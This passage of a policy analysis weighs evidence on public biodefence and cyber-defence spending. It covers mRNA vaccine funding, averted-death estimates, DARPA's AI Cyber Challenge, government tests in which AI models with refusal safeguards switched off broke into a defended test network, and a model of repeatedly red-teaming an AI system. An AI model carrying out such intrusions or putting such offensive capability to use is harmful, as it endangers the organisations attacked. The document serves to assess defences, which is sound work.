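- Laboratories. A new national biodefence centre cost $188m to build, and a planned laboratory for animal diseases was the main reason for the increase in the 2014 budget.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put biodefence spending at $12.1bn for 2022, excluding emergency Covid money. That figure includes general pandemic preparedness, so it is not comparable with the earlier totals.

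### Public money behind the mRNA vaccines

The largest measurable benefit came from Covid vaccines. The two most used in the United States rely on messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells use as instructions to make a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the American government invested $337m in this technology between 1985 and 2019, in 2022 dollars. Lalani and colleagues identified 205 researchers behind the key inventions and traced their papers to 2,676 grants from the National Institutes of Health. The estimate includes the 34 grants they judged directly relevant, plus military and emergency-preparedness contracts. It excludes another 603 grants, worth $5.9bn, that were indirectly connected.

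Almost two thirds of the $337m came from defence and emergency agencies. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops medical products for emergencies, gave Moderna $148m to work on a Zika vaccine. The Department of Defense spent $72m, mostly on vaccine development at Moderna and the German company CureVac. In 2013, CureVac's rabies vaccine became the first mRNA vaccine to enter a human trial. The National Institutes of Health provided the other $116m.

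None of these agencies could have known that the technology would matter most against a new coronavirus. In one essential discovery, scientists studying a failed 1966 vaccine for a common childhood infection learned which form of a viral protein makes the best target. They applied this to the Covid virus within weeks. This is an argument for funding methods that work against many diseases instead of trying to guess the next one.

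Between the start of the pandemic and March 2022, the government spent far more, about $31.6bn. Some $29.2bn of that paid for two billion doses, including doses it ordered before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

### How many deaths the vaccines averted

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the epidemic with and without vaccines in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. When they fitted their model to officially reported Covid deaths, they estimated that vaccines had averted 14.4 million deaths in a year. When they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, the estimate rose to 19.8 million, or 63 per cent of the deaths in the simulation without vaccines.

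Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, reached a much lower figure of 2.5 million over almost four years. They divided the world's population into groups, mainly by age, and calculated for each group

deaths averted = N × I × F × E

where N is the number of people, I the share who would have caught Covid without vaccination, F the share of infections that kill, and E the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents. The journal version, which appeared in 2025, kept the same estimate, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*.

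A third group, at the University of Southern California and Brown University, studied how vaccination affected death rates from all causes. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes their results.

| Estimate | Period and area | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, from excess deaths | First year, 185 countries and territories | 19.8m (19.1m–20.4m) |
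| Watson and colleagues, from reported Covid deaths | First year, 185 countries and territories | 14.4m (13.7m–15.9m) |
| Southern California and Brown, reported by CIDRAP | First eight months, 141 countries | 2.4m |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Late 2020 to October 2024, worldwide | 2.5m (1.4m–4.0m) |

The highest and lowest estimates are even further apart than they look, because they cover different periods. Ioannidis and colleagues place more than half of their 2.5 million averted deaths after November 2021, when the Omicron variant took over. For roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied, Ioannidis and colleagues estimate only about 1.1 million.

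Small disagreements about each factor produce a large gap because the factors multiply. Suppose that, among a million older people, 20 per cent would catch Covid, 2 per cent of infections would be fatal, and the vaccine would prevent 75 per cent of those deaths. The vaccine would then save 3,000 lives. With figures of 40, 3 and 90 per cent, it would save 10,800. Ioannidis and colleagues used the 20 and 75 per cent figures for the period before Omicron, and the other percentages are illustrative. Ioannidis and colleagues think the earlier model assumed too high a death rate among the infected, especially the elderly, and relied on measurements of effectiveness taken soon after vaccination, before protection faded.

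The studies also differ in what they assume would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way, although many countries lifted restrictions because they had vaccines. People would probably have been more careful without them, so this assumption makes the estimate too high. Ioannidis and colleagues left out the benefits of slowing the spread of the virus and keeping hospitals from filling up, which made up about a fifth of the total benefit in Watson's model. The narrow ranges around the high estimates reflect uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that its assumptions are wrong.

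Even on the low estimate of deaths prevented, the vaccines were a good investment. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing and delivering them at $79.4bn and the net return at $60 to $809 per dollar, depending on how health is valued. Those returns are based on the estimate of 19.8 million deaths prevented. If all the benefits were scaled down in proportion to the low estimate for the same year, they would still be about three times the cost under the most cautious valuation.

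### How much of this to credit to earlier research

Everyone who helped to develop, make and deliver Covid vaccines shares the credit for these benefits. Many people outside the United States received vaccines that did not use mRNA, and the Canadian government paid for much of the early work on the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. Benjamin and colleagues left research from before 2020 out of their costs because that money was already spent, so the return they calculated cannot show whether the earlier research was worth funding.

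Without the $337m, mRNA vaccines would probably have arrived later. Nobody has measured the delay, but suppose it would have been one month. On the low estimate, Covid vaccines averted an average of about 90,000 deaths a month in their first year, so the early research would have cost about $3,700 per death averted. That figure is too low, because it counts only the research that turned out to matter. Dividing all $78.8bn of civilian biodefence spending by the same number of deaths gives almost $900,000 per death, which is too high, because the money also bought other things. For a government choosing research in 2001, the cost per death averted would have been somewhere between the two.

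The early research almost certainly reduced the harm from Covid but did not come close to offsetting it, since the pandemic still killed more than a million Americans. A decline in general preparedness may partly explain this. According to Sell and Watson, the 2014 budget proposed 30 per cent less for state and local preparedness than the government had spent in 2002, and 46 per cent less for preparing hospitals than in 2006.

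### A smallpox vaccine used against mpox

The smallpox virus now exists only in two authorised laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The size of the threat of an outbreak is uncertain, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), but the United States has spent heavily on preparing for one. Jynneos was the first smallpox vaccine developed under Project BioShield, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves freeze-dried version of Jynneos mpox vaccine*. In 2022, it became the main vaccine against mpox, a related disease that had spread from Africa to more than a hundred countries. *Recent Advances in Mpox Epidemic* reports that two doses are 66 to 86 per cent effective against mpox.

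Katsandres, Scheele and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the manufacturer, reviewed attempts to measure the vaccine's benefit in *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak*. Estimates of the share of cases that the vaccine prevented ranged from about 10 per cent in England to 79 per cent in Washington, DC. New American cases peaked in early August 2022, at almost the same time as the number of first doses given, so something else must have helped to end the outbreak. Many of the gay and bisexual men most at risk had reduced their number of sexual partners.

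In the model that the reviewers chose as the best fit for the whole United States, vaccination alone would have prevented about 21 per cent of cases, changes in behaviour alone about 15 per cent, and both together 64 per cent. About 30,000 cases occurred, which implies that there would have been about 84,000 with neither. With changes in behaviour but no vaccine, there would have been about 71,000, so adding the vaccine prevented a further 41,000. If the vaccine is counted first and the changes in behaviour are added afterwards, the number attributed to the vaccine falls to about 18,000. Both figures are valid, because there is no single correct way to divide the credit between two defences that strengthen each other.

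The stockpile was also less useful than it could have been. It held about 20 million doses of Jynneos when the outbreak began, but most had expired, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, which cites the *New York Times*. In the English model, starting vaccination earlier could have prevented 4.5 times as many infections. A stockpile needs a permanent budget to replace expired doses, even in years without an outbreak.

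### New laboratories and the source of the anthrax letters

Biodefence research can raise the threat, T, by giving more people access to dangerous organisms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2009 that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level had risen from about 400 in 2004 to more than 1,300 in 2008. No agency was responsible for working out how many the country needed. In 2015, the Department of Defense discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent out live anthrax in samples that were supposed to be dead.

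The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from inside the biodefence programme and that Bruce Ivins alone was responsible. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland for almost three decades. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the government closed the case in 2010.

No court ever tested the evidence. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove one. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The government had also earlier pursued the wrong scientist and paid him millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit. The FBI maintained that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, including Ivins's behaviour and late hours in the laboratory, not only on genetics.

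Both the anthrax and the attacker in the 2001 letter attacks came from the US biodefence programme, if the FBI was right, and the attacks led to the programme's expansion. If each person with access to dangerous pathogens had a one in 200,000 chance of misusing them in any year, there would be an attack about every 20 years on average with 10,000 such people, and about every seven with 30,000. Better screening could offset the added risk, and a 2002 law requires background checks, but these work less well against a trusted employee who changes after years in the job.

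Covid may be the largest harm caused by research on dangerous viruses, but nobody has established whether it spread to people from animals or through a laboratory accident. If it was an accident, that research may have caused far more deaths than biodefence has prevented.

### The microbiologists' protest

In 2005, more than 750 American microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health, complaining that the agency was giving too much money to research on organisms that might serve as weapons but rarely made Americans ill. By their count, grants for a group of these organisms had increased about fifteenfold since the late 1990s, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27 per cent.

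The agency's leaders replied that Congress would not have given them the money except for biodefence. If so, the new money did not come out of the budget for common diseases. It could still have drawn scientists away from those diseases, since researchers tend to apply where grants are easiest to win. Any resulting deaths would count against the programme, but they would be spread over many years and diseases, and nobody could trace them to a particular grant.

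The mRNA research suggests that the two kinds of work were less separate than the protest implied, since the institute that ran most of the civilian biodefence research also provided most of the National Institutes of Health's early funding for mRNA vaccines.

### Why a count of zero attacks proves little

Researchers could compare recorded cases and deaths from covid and mpox with a model, but they have no such record for deterrence. A terrorist group that expects hospitals to have the right vaccine may choose another weapon or give up, and nobody can count the attacks it decided against.

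In the 20 years after the anthrax letters, the United States recorded no deaths from a biological attack. It had recorded none in the 20 years before them either, when it spent far less on biodefence. (The largest attack of that earlier period, by a religious group in Oregon in 1984, made about 750 people ill.)

Suppose that deadly attacks happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is

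e^(−rt)

If attacks happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of 20 years without one is 37 per cent. If biodefence halves that rate, the chance is 61 per cent. Someone who initially thought the programme was equally likely to have halved the rate or done nothing should, after 20 years without an attack, put the chance that it worked at about 62 per cent. If attacks happen only once a century without the programme, the same 20 years raises that estimate from 50 to just 53 per cent.

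Twenty years without an attack are also consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as one attack every seven years. The risk depends on how many people an attack would kill as well as how often attacks occur. An attack that killed a million people once every thousand years would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, yet most people would never see one in their lifetime.

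Deterrence is hard to judge from the budget. Only 2 per cent of biodefence money between 2001 and 2007 went to preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. The Office of Management and Budget explains that when government experts later sorted the spending by purpose, they dropped "deterrence" as a category because it overlapped with the others.

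Evidence from natural outbreaks applies only partly to attacks. A vaccine protects people however an outbreak began, but an attacker can choose a disease for which no vaccine exists. Smallpox is a known threat, but the National Academies point out that nobody can measure how well the newer vaccines work against it, because nobody has the disease. Regulators rely on animal experiments and comparisons with older vaccines. The programme may well have reduced the risk of a deadly attack, but the added laboratories could also have increased it, and the record is not enough to tell which effect was larger.

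### What would show that the AI Biosecurity Lab works

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100m of public money, will face the same problem. The Cabinet Office says the lab's first two tasks will be to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation and will work with the agencies responsible for human and animal health. It will also collaborate with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology. The announcement sets no targets for either task, but some could be based on natural outbreaks.

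To test detection, the Lab could run its system on data from past outbreaks that the system has not seen, and count how many days sooner it raises the alarm. In an outbreak that doubles every five days, a warning ten days earlier means a quarter as many infections when the response begins. The Lab would also have to publish the number of false alarms, because health officials will stop responding to a system that is often wrong. It could then introduce the system first in randomly chosen regions, and compare how quickly officials in each region detect winter outbreaks.

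The time that matters for vaccines is from identifying a disease to having doses people can use. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI system that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved very little of that time. The Lab could save much more by shortening trials or manufacturing, so its plan to work with the British medicines regulator may be as important as its access to advanced models.

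An evaluator should also record the side effects from the start: how many people gain access to restricted models and data, whether anyone misuses them, and which employers lose staff to the Lab.

Success against natural outbreaks would show that the Lab had lowered risk, but not that it had offset the danger from AI. To test whether it had, independent experts could simulate an attack every year, without telling the defenders what to expect, and assume that the attackers have the best AI available at the time. If the estimated harm fell or stayed level while the attackers' AI improved, defences would be keeping up. The experts could measure the Lab's contribution by repeating each exercise without its tools.

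## What public spending on cyber defence has achieved

Cyber defence offers a better test than biodefence of whether public money can prevent harm. Cyberattacks happen every day, and governments have already paid for AI that protects ordinary software, whereas biological attacks are too rare to show whether a defence against them works.

Governments often spend this money on finding and repairing flaws, which are mistakes in a program that an intruder can exploit. Someone must find the flaw, preferably before an attacker does. A programmer or an AI system must then write a repair that removes it without breaking the program, and users must install the repair. Even then, the work reduces harm only if successful attacks fall, which may not happen if intruders can use another flaw or a stolen password.

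### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Competitors built AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Prizes totalled $29.5m, according to DARPA (2024), and finalists had to agree to release their systems to the public.

DARPA, a military agency, was paying for civilian protection, because the competition concerned free software that hospitals, banks and utilities use. The estimate of about $1.5bn a year for American civilian AI research excludes DARPA's spending, so it does not include this programme.

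Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the organisers' records and the teams' code. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they are frank about the competition's weaknesses. In August 2025, the seven finalists, out of 42 entrants, ran their systems without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. For the scored tasks, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source programs. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not have learned the answers in training.

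The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate the share that the systems found. Nobody can do this for ordinary software, where the total is unknown. A working repair earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two. Teams lost points for slow or inaccurate work.

The results, from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), were much better than in the previous year's semifinal:

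| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that the teams found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws that the teams repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws that the teams found | 1 | 18 |

These are combined totals, so someone who used only one of the systems would find and repair fewer flaws. The rules also changed between the two rounds. In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could score for a repair, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

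DARPA counted 18 real flaws, meaning mistakes that nobody had planted, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with repairs for 12. The software's maintainers independently found and repaired one of them at about the same time.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But according to DARPA's results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" could be any successful step, such as proving that a flaw existed. The teams spent about $359,000 in all on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted as repaired. This is still cheap for a serious flaw, but it leaves out the prizes, the cost of building the systems and the time people spent checking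 the results.

### How good the repairs were

The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. A maintainer needs longer, because someone has to check that the repair is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far automatic checks can replace that person. They gave the planted flaws to two AI repair tools and kept the repairs that passed every automatic test. Two experts then read each of these repairs and judged 38 per cent of one tool's and 46 per cent of the other's to be wrong. Some wrong repairs stopped the program from crashing without removing the underlying mistake. Others changed what the program did or introduced a new flaw. The two highest-scoring systems in the competition did better, getting about 16 and 21 per cent of their repairs wrong. All these tools relied on language models from 2025 or earlier, so current systems probably make fewer such mistakes.

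The planted flaws were also not especially hard to find. A standard technique that predates language models found 34 of the 63 under laboratory conditions. The winning team scored 393 points and the runner-up 219, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability, because several systems broke down during the final. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing, which may have crashed two systems.

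The competition therefore showed that AI could find and repair many flaws at low cost, but it revealed less about how well AI would handle the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small volunteer project also cannot easily run systems designed for large groups of rented computers.

DARPA tried to close this gap by offering finalists another $1.4m to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 for each flaw. The teams have kept finding flaws since the payments ended, which suggests that the public money had a lasting effect.

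### Whether finding flaws makes people safer

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned the value of finding and repairing software flaws in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a program contains thousands of flaws, repairing a hundred barely changes an attacker's chance of finding one. Rescorla examined records of flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that flaws were becoming scarcer. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who has not installed the repair in more danger.

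Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with an unknown flaw, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance of finding it this year. If nobody else looks for it, an average of 50 organisations will be exposed to attack. Now suppose a public programme finds the flaw and publishes a repair, but 300 organisations are slow to install it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that attackers study the repair and exploit the flaw, an average of 60 organisations will be exposed, so the discovery has made things slightly worse. If only 100 organisations are slow to install the repair, the average falls to 20 and the discovery has helped.

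AI weakens Rescorla's objection by making attackers more likely to find the flaw themselves. If the chance of this rises from 5 to 40 per cent, leaving the flaw alone exposes 400 organisations on average. Publishing a repair would expose at most the 300 slow ones, even if attackers exploited every flaw that a repair revealed.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result about whether software gets safer with age. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. About 62 per cent of the flaws reported during that period were already present when it began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, as one would expect if fewer remained to be found. But progress was slow, with the median old flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

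Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so reports might also have fallen because researchers lost interest in old code. The result may not apply to less careful developers. Still, it shows that a finite supply of flaws can shrink over a few years if programmers do not keep adding new ones.

### Fewer memory flaws in Android

Google has had more success by preventing flaws than by hunting for them. Many of the most serious flaws are memory errors, and languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. From about 2019, the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, wrote more and more of their new code in such languages and left most of the old code as it was.

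Memory flaws reported in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and Google put it below 20 per cent in 2025.

Old code remained in use, but its flaws became rarer as people found and repaired them, much as Ozment and Schechter had observed. Most memory flaws had been in new or recently changed code, so writing new code in a different language removed their main source. It also spares users from installing urgent repairs, because the flaws never reach them.

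The Android figures are better evidence than a count of repairs, because they measure how many flaws of one kind people still find. They do not show how many attacks Google prevented, and other improvements to Android security may explain part of the fall. Google paid for the work and gained from a safer product. Public money would add more where no company has that incentive, as with the old, widely shared code that Fist and colleagues want the American government to translate into Rust.

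### What AI could do to a well-built network in December 2026

While defenders were repairing flaws, AI models became much better at breaking in. The publicly funded AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to attack imitation company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended one called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

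AISI took five months to build Zero Energy with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
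|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time on this network. They provide little evidence of how it would do on other networks.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse harmful requests, and that the results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

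A typical attempt took 15 hours, so a company whose staff respond to alarms at any hour might have stopped the intruder. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it might have finished overnight at a company whose staff go home at six. The test is strong evidence that good network design is no longer enough without people or systems that respond to an intrusion.

Safeguards also protect people only until attackers can get an equally good model without them. An earlier AISI analysis found that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict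 whether such models will match the most recent advances.

### Attacks and repairs in 2026

Software companies repaired flaws at a record rate in the summer of 2026 without a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In the autumn, large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

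Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported such incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both announcements can be true. Criminals may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or attacks may have begun to rise too recently to appear in the earlier figures. Organisations may also have become better at recognising when an attacker uses AI.

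The NCSC added that the attackers were using AI to exploit known weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and were exploiting no new ones. Installing existing patches and fixing other known weaknesses might have stopped these attacks, but finding more flaws would not have.

Some of the attackers' software was originally a tool for testing defences, which is the kind of spillover that critics of protective research fear. The tool the NCSC mentioned most prominently was not one of the seven systems from DARPA's competition. But those systems are also public, and anyone who uses them to find a flaw can choose not to report it.

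Data on repair times are older. In 2025, an annual study of security breaches by Verizon, an American telephone company, found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in equipment that connects them to the internet over the year. The median repair took 32 days. An AI system that writes a repair in 45 minutes instead of a week saves little time overall if the user then waits a month to install it.

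AI-assisted attacks rose even as companies made repairs at record speed, so the evidence does not show that defence has offset the advance in AI. Public spending may still have lowered risk, because attacks might have done more damage without the repairs, but no published comparison shows by how much.

### Why organisations with few security staff benefit last

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI will widen the gap between well-defended organisations and the rest. Murphy and Stone (2025) describe "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software, employ few security specialists and are slow to install security updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing such updates within two weeks, 40 per cent required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, and 19 per cent had given staff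 any security training in the past year.

Many of these businesses have escaped serious attack because skilled criminals are scarce and prefer richer targets. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 2 per cent chance of earning $200,000, so it earns $4,000 on average. A criminal who has to spend $10,000 on skilled labour will leave the company alone. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect many such organisations to invest more only after an attack has harmed them.

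They also note that a company rarely pays for all the damage when criminals steal its customers' data. It therefore has too little reason to protect that data, which is an argument for public money or regulation. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

The DARPA teams had the same difficulty. A researcher at Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Many operators run specialised machines on which software fixes are hard to test, so their caution is often reasonable.

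Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success with medical devices. It worked with the American health department and hospital suppliers, and together they repaired many flaws. This suggests that funders can reach a weak organisation more easily through its suppliers. If a manufacturer uses a repaired version of a shared program in its next product, a hospital benefits without hiring anyone. The hospital still has to buy or install that version, which may take years for an expensive machine.

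### Giving defenders stronger models first

Defenders could gain time if developers let them use powerful models before everyone else, an approach advocates call differential access. A developer would release models with weak cyber skills widely and encourage defenders to use them. It would give more capable models only to defenders whose identity and security it had checked, and would limit the most dangerous models to a handful of closely supervised users.

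OpenAI has a programme of this kind called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers introduced in August. The lower tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards removed, and the upper tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for more advanced security work. In tests of requests for such work, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent, the lower-tier model to 2 per cent and the ordinary version to 1.5 per cent. Defenders therefore need the upper tier for the most demanding work. These figures measure how often the models responded, not how useful their answers were.

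Whether a head start helps defenders depends on the slowest step in finding flaws, repairing them and installing the repairs. Suppose selected defenders receive a model three months before the public, and a downloadable model matches it five months after the public release. If the defenders need two months to find and repair the most serious flaws, users have six months to install the repairs. That is plenty of time for a company that updates its software monthly but too little for a hospital that updates yearly.

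Daybreak also lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into products for their customers. This could help organisations that have no specialists but can afford the products. Governments could also employ a team to use a restricted model on behalf of hospitals and local councils. The team could test their networks and help fix weaknesses without giving the model to organisations that might fail to keep it secure. Most of the money would pay for staff rather than new research. The team's records of weaknesses in all these networks would be an attractive target for spies.

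Developers have to decide who counts as a defender. Strict rules would exclude many independent researchers who find flaws in free software, while loose rules would let in criminals. Keeping a model private also offers limited protection, because a published repair reveals something about the flaw the model found.

### Which links in the chain have been measured

The evidence is best for the first two links. DARPA's competition measured how many planted flaws AI systems could find and repair, and expert reviewers measured how often the repairs were wrong. For installation, surveys cover what businesses intend to do and some data show how long they take, but there is little evidence on whether public programmes make them faster. The effect on attacks is the least certain, because the NCSC's reports describe a trend without showing what caused it.

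A rough calculation shows why the later links matter. The share of harm that repairs prevent is the share of flaws that defenders find and repair in time, multiplied by the share of users who install the repairs in time and by the share of harm that comes from such flaws. The 68 per cent below comes from DARPA's final, which used planted flaws rather than real ones. The 32 per cent comes from the British survey, which asked about update policies rather than installed updates. The other numbers are assumptions.

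| Case | Found and repaired | Installed in time | Harm from such flaws | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 68% | 32% | 50% | 11% |
| Perfect finding and repair | 100% | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| Faster installation | 68% | 80% | 50% | 27% |
| Faster installation, but half of these attacks succeed another way | 68% | 80% | 25% | 14% |

In this example, getting more users to install repairs prevents far more harm than perfecting the AI that writes them. The last row shows how much of the gain could disappear if attackers switched to stolen passwords or other methods, which is a real possibility. Martin reported that when AI models reached outside systems during several companies' security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, including passwords and other credentials that their owners had left exposed.

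A government could measure the last two links by offering a group of hospitals or councils free help with updates and monitoring, and choosing at random which receive it first. After a year, it could compare how quickly the two groups installed updates, how many intrusions each suffered and how much damage followed. Independent testers would have to look for intrusions in both groups, because organisations with better monitoring would otherwise detect more intrusions and appear less safe.

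## Whether protection can keep pace as capabilities grow

A programme that offsets this year's danger may fall short next year if AI keeps improving. Economists and security researchers have built mathematical models of how fast protection has to grow. In some, the number of weak points is fixed, so defenders can eventually cover them all. In others, danger grows along with the economy, and defenders have to keep doing more.

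### Covering a fixed set of weak points

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on how much both sides invest, and that growing investment on both sides often favours attackers at first and defenders later. They use the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because an attacker can go round it, so finishing the wall adds much more protection than starting it did.

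In their model of software, a program contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. On average, that leaves the attacker with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With ten flaws in the program, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
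|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

The effect of publicly funded tools therefore depends on who can use them. If each side finds two flaws and a new tool doubles what only the defender finds, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 1.6 to 1.2. If the funder publishes the tool and both sides find four, the attacker's usable flaws rise to 2.4. Publishing is much safer when the search is nearly complete. If a shared tool helps both sides find nine flaws instead of six, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 2.4 to 0.9.

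Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, or therefore which row of the table describes it. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. But attackers and defenders may use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

Murphy and Stone point out that the argument assumes defenders invest. If the attacker goes from finding two flaws to finding eight while the defender still finds two, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 6.4. A small company with old software and no security staff is closer to this situation.

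Missile defence does not follow this pattern, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they could block every path to the target. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the missile it aims at, and every missile that gets through hits. On average, one missile hits when ten missiles face ten interceptors, and ten hit when there are a hundred of each. To keep the average at one against a hundred missiles, the defender needs two hundred interceptors, two for each missile. A tenfold increase in attack therefore requires a twentyfold increase in defence.

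Garfinkel and Dafoe leave biological attacks for later research. There are far too many possible viruses to make a vaccine against each, so defenders could hope to cover them all only with measures that work against many at once, such as cleaner indoor air.

### Finding attacks and repairing the damage

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who repeatedly tests an AI system and repairs the weaknesses that the tests reveal. They assume that repairs work and that later updates do not undo them. If there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance q of finding any given one that still works, then

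ln(N/f)/q

rounds are enough to block them all, with a chance of failure no greater than f. With 1,000 possible attacks, a 5 per cent chance of finding each and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the defender needs at most 231 rounds. A million possible attacks would raise this to only 369 rounds, but a fall in q from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 1,152. Public money for testing may therefore do more good if it pays for methods that find unusual attacks than if it pays for more rounds of the same tests.

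AI systems also gain new abilities, which create new ways to attack them. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can eventually block each one and still always be vulnerable to a newer one.

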